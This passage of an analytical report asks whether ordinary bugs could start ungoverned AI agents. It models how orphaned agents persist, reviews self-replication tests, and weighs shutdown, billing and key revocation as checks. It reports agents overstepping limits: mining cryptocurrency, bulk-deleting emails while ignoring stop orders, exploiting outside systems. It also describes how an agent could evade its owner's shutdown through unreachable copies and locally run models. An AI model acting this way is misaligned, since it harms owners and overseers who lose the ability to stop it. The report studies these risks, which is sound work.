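On this evidence the weak claim is very likely true, and bugs have probably produced many small, short-lived examples. No published case documents every part of it, with both a log of an orphan's model calls and an account holder who didn't know about them. Such cases would be hard to collect, because an orphan that finishes after ten minutes costs a few dollars at most and nobody has much reason to write about it.

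### How long a group of orphans would last

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a fault leaves 1,000 orphaned agents running, and each has a 20% chance every day of stopping because a person finds it, the machine restarts or the budget runs out. After n days, 1,000 × 0.8ⁿ are left, which is 800 after one day, 210 after a week, 44 after two weeks and about one after 30 days.

The average orphan lasts five days, so together they run for about 5,000 days. If each cost $4.80 a day, like the half-hourly checking job described earlier, the total would be $24,000. That could be a serious loss for one company, but a thousand users losing $24 each might not notice.

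The result changes if survivors start new agents. If each orphan that survives the day starts an average of g new agents, the population changes by a factor of 0.8 × (1 + g) each day. It holds steady when g is 0.25, or one new agent per survivor every four days.

| New agents per survivor per day | Agents left after 30 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 294 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 3,243 |
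| 0.5 | About 237,000 |

If each orphan has a chance s of stopping on a given day, the break-even rate is s/(1 − s) new agents per survivor per day. If half the orphans stopped each day, each survivor would have to start one new agent a day to keep the population steady. If only 5% stopped, one every 19 days would be enough. Better detection therefore raises the break-even rate, even if it doesn't find every agent.

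The example probably makes orphans look easier to get rid of than they are, because it gives them all the same chance of stopping. Suppose instead that 900 of them have a 22% chance of stopping each day, and the other 100, on machines that nobody checks, have a 2% chance. The average is still 20% on the first day, but after 30 days about 55 are left, almost all of them from the hidden group. The hidden agents could keep up their numbers if each started only one new agent every 49 days on average, as long as the new ones were equally hard to find.

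The example also assumes that orphans stop independently of each other. A single framework update or a block by the model provider could stop nearly all of them on the same day.

Bugs could keep some orphans running at all times, even if no orphan ever started another agent. Suppose people run ten million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 leaves a live orphan, adding 100 orphans a day. If each orphan has a 20% chance of stopping each day, the population settles at 500, although each orphan lasts only about five days on average. A lasting presence of ungoverned agents therefore doesn't prove the strong claim.

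### Renewal without copying

Cron jobs, supervisors and goal modes can already restart agents. A bug in any of these could restart an agent that isn't trying to keep itself running.

In a hypothetical case, a weekly agent is told to make sure that someone follows up on unfinished work, and it does this by scheduling a new weekly job without checking whether one already exists. Every job then adds another each week, so one job becomes 1,024 after ten weeks. At 25 cents a run, those jobs cost $256 a week. Four weeks later, there are 16,384 jobs costing more than $4,000 a week, and finance staff would probably question the expense.

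If each job instead deleted itself after scheduling exactly one replacement, the cost would stay at 25 cents a week, and the chain could go on for years. Rapid growth makes agents easy to find, so the longest-lasting runaways are likely to be those that hardly grow.

This chain would meet a modest version of the strong claim, since it keeps running after everybody has forgotten it. But it would end if the owner shut down the one machine or closed the one account it depends on. To keep running after the owner decided to stop them, the agents would have to move somewhere the owner doesn't control.

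### What the copying tests measured

Three publications report tests of whether agents can or will copy themselves: *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

| Tests | Did the task call for copying? | What the agents did | Result |
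|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Added copies in a computer cluster they already managed | Depending on the model, 0% to 100% of trials produced more copies than the task needed |
| AI Security Institute | Yes, as separate steps | Completed simplified parts of the copying process | Best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Air and colleagues | Yes | Broke into practice servers and set up a working model there | Success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, not counting refusals |

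Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing accidental spawning. In their load-balancing task, an agent ran an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The instructions did not mention copying. Claude Sonnet 4 made two copies in each of its ten trials, the number the task required. Qwen-2.5-72B made 66 copies across ten trials, exceeding the required number every time. GPT-4o exceeded it in only one trial but made 38 copies in total. If its other trials produced about two each, that one trial produced about 20.

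Telling the agents not to use cluster resources worked for some models and not others. With the instruction, o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials instead of 90%, but Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off still did so in 90% instead of 100%. Instructions therefore don't reliably limit copying, just as they don't reliably limit the spawning of subagents.

"Self-replication" is a rather dramatic name for what happened in this task. The agents used a standard command to run more instances of their own service on machines they had permission to manage, as operations software routinely does. The results are better evidence for accidental over-spawning than for agents that spread. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports an earlier test with a similar design, places the risk in the agent's own decision to copy itself after it recognizes a condition such as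 sustained heavy load. Heavy load is common, so agents in a badly designed system could start copying themselves without any unusual trigger.

The AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, measures ability. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing the model there and keeping it running. The rise from under 5% to over 60% covers 11 of the 20 groups. The best models did well at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled to install the model and keep it running.

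The AI Security Institute thinks current models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without being detected. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would have only a 13% chance of completing all four. The tests also simulate some outside services, such as payment processors. The Institute therefore treats failure on the tests as more informative than success, since a model that can't do the parts probably can't do the whole, but a model that can do them all might still fail in real conditions.

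Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence a few months later. In one run, a smaller model with publicly available weights copied itself across three more machines in under three hours, with no human help after the first prompt. This weakens the argument that models can do the steps only separately. But the practice servers each had a single simple weakness and no defenses, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. The researchers suspect that finding vulnerable machines with suitable hardware would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The Claude models copied an open-weight model instead of themselves, because they have no access to their own weights.

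Whether an ordinary bug could start ungoverned activity depends more on an agent's inclination to copy itself than on its ability to do so. In both sets of ability tests, the researchers asked the agents to copy themselves. The AI Security Institute has seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues point out that tests that produce attempts usually include a specific trigger, such as telling a model that it will soon be replaced. A crash or a missing time limit doesn't give an agent a reason to look for another server. An agent might still look for one if its task seemed to require more computing power, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues set up.

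In its 2024 rogue replication model, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. At that time, no one had shown the whole process working, even against a practice target. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has since dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. The companies made these changes over roughly the same period in which the measured ability rose.

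### Bills, restarts and revoked keys

The main objection to the strong claim is that agents need computing power, which somebody has to pay for, and a bug doesn't give an agent an income. Once the payments stop, the provider cuts off access, which should end an unplanned runaway.

Payments can continue for a long time without anyone deciding to make them, as Albergotti's automatic top-ups did. A company account may combine thousands of agents in one invoice, and the $4.80-a-day checking job would add only $1,752 over a year, about three days of model use by a typical OpenAI researcher. So the objection doesn't reliably rule out months of unnoticed activity, but indefinite activity is much less likely because payment cards expire, companies close accounts and providers retire old models.

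Restarting a server ends leftover processes but not cron jobs, and many servers run for months without a restart. A scheduled job has to be in a list somewhere, though, and anyone who looks at the list can delete the job.

A provider can also revoke the orphan's API key, but an orphan using a model that runs locally, on hardware the user owns or rents, has no such provider to send a bill or block its requests. The smaller models in Air and colleagues' tests ran on a processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a month of continuous use would cost between $720 and $1,440. If the company owned the processor, the only sign might be that other people's jobs were running slowly.

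The person who controls the machine can still turn it off. The replies to the objection therefore show how an orphan could survive neglect, sometimes for a long time, but not how it could survive once its owner had found it and wanted it gone. For that, the agent would need a working copy on a machine the owner couldn't reach, and a way to pay for that machine or steal access to it. No ordinary bug is known to have produced either.

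### A copying mistake in 1988

The Morris worm is evidence that accidents can cause uncontrolled copying. It was a program that spread between computers on the early internet, and a mistake about its copying rate caused most of the damage, according to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He designed the worm to use little computing time and to install itself only on computers that didn't report having a copy. But a programmer could block the worm by making a computer always report a copy, so Morris had it install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

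Morris expected shutdowns to limit the number of copies, because shutting down a computer killed the worm and most computers shut down every week or two. In the model above, with a shutdown every ten days on average, the number of copies on infected machines would have held steady if each copy started a new one about every nine days. At one new copy for every seven yes answers, each worm could have reached an infected machine about three times every four days without the number of copies growing. Worms reached infected machines far more often than Morris expected. Copies accumulated until machines crashed or stopped responding, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

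Morris soon realized what his worm was doing, but for a while he couldn't stop it. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message didn't arrive in time.

But the Morris worm is weak evidence that an ordinary bug could start such activity. Morris wrote the worm to break into computers and copy itself, released it from MIT to disguise where it came from, and made it hard to kill. His mistake only made it copy too quickly, which overloaded machines and exposed the worm. If he had chosen a lower reinfection rate, it might have stayed on many of those computers for much longer.

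Like the worm, an agent framework contains code for starting new copies, and a bug in that code could make it spawn them much too fast. However, Codex and Claude Code launch subagents within the user's own account and permissions, and a wrong number in the code wouldn't make them break into other computers. For that to happen, a model would have to choose to do it, or a person would have to tell it to.

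The appeal court upheld Morris's conviction even though he hadn't meant to cause the damage, because the law required only that he had intended the unauthorized access. Congress had excluded access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". Someone whose orphaned agents accessed other people's computers because of a bug would have had a stronger defense under the law as it then stood.

### Who has argued for or against an accidental origin

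Few people have addressed this question directly. Most writing on uncontrolled agents assumes either that someone releases them deliberately or that they pursue their own goals. Air and colleagues discuss both possibilities but not bugs. They expect agents to become more likely to pursue their own goals as companies train models for longer tasks, because an agent that avoids shutdown and controls more resources has a better chance of finishing its work.

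Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks serious loss of control has already happened. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* quotes him as saying that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents. An accident would worry him too, since his argument doesn't depend on how the activity started. But the agents in his example recognized limits and crossed them, so it doesn't show that an ordinary bug could start ungoverned activity.

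A Fortune commentary (2026) argued that three incidents in three weeks amounted to a pattern and that rogue AI was no longer hypothetical. In one, a Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. This is the most relevant incident if the report is accurate, because unpaid bills might not stop an agent that can earn money. The company hadn't explained what happened, so it isn't known whether a configuration error was involved. In another incident, an agent bulk-deleted the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, and ignored her instructions to stop. She was watching and shut it down.

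Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides more important issues. That is a reasonable complaint about forgotten cron jobs and orphaned subagents, where talk of rebellion would lead people to look for motives instead of a missing time limit. The complaint fits the Hugging Face attack less well, since the agents there wrote down that what they were doing was out of bounds.

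The practitioner's essay about scheduled jobs comes closest to arguing for an accidental origin. It attributes the growing number of unowned jobs to how people and agents talk to each other, rather than to anyone's mistake. This supports the weak claim and the version of the strong claim in which jobs run on a forgotten account, but it gives no reason to expect agents to spread beyond that account.

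Meta's misconfigured test is mixed evidence that an ordinary bug could start ungoverned agent activity. Tom's Guide reports that a testing company called Irregular gave Meta's model internet access by mistake, and the model then exploited a weakness in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. An ordinary error made this possible, and no one at Meta intended it. But the error only gave the model internet access. The model still had to find and exploit the weakness, and it was taking a cybersecurity test at the time.

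The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An orphaned agent that nobody knows about is ungoverned, but it might not meet that definition if it would end at the first stop signal. Many of the agents that ordinary bugs leave behind are probably like this, and most of the work of stopping them is finding them.
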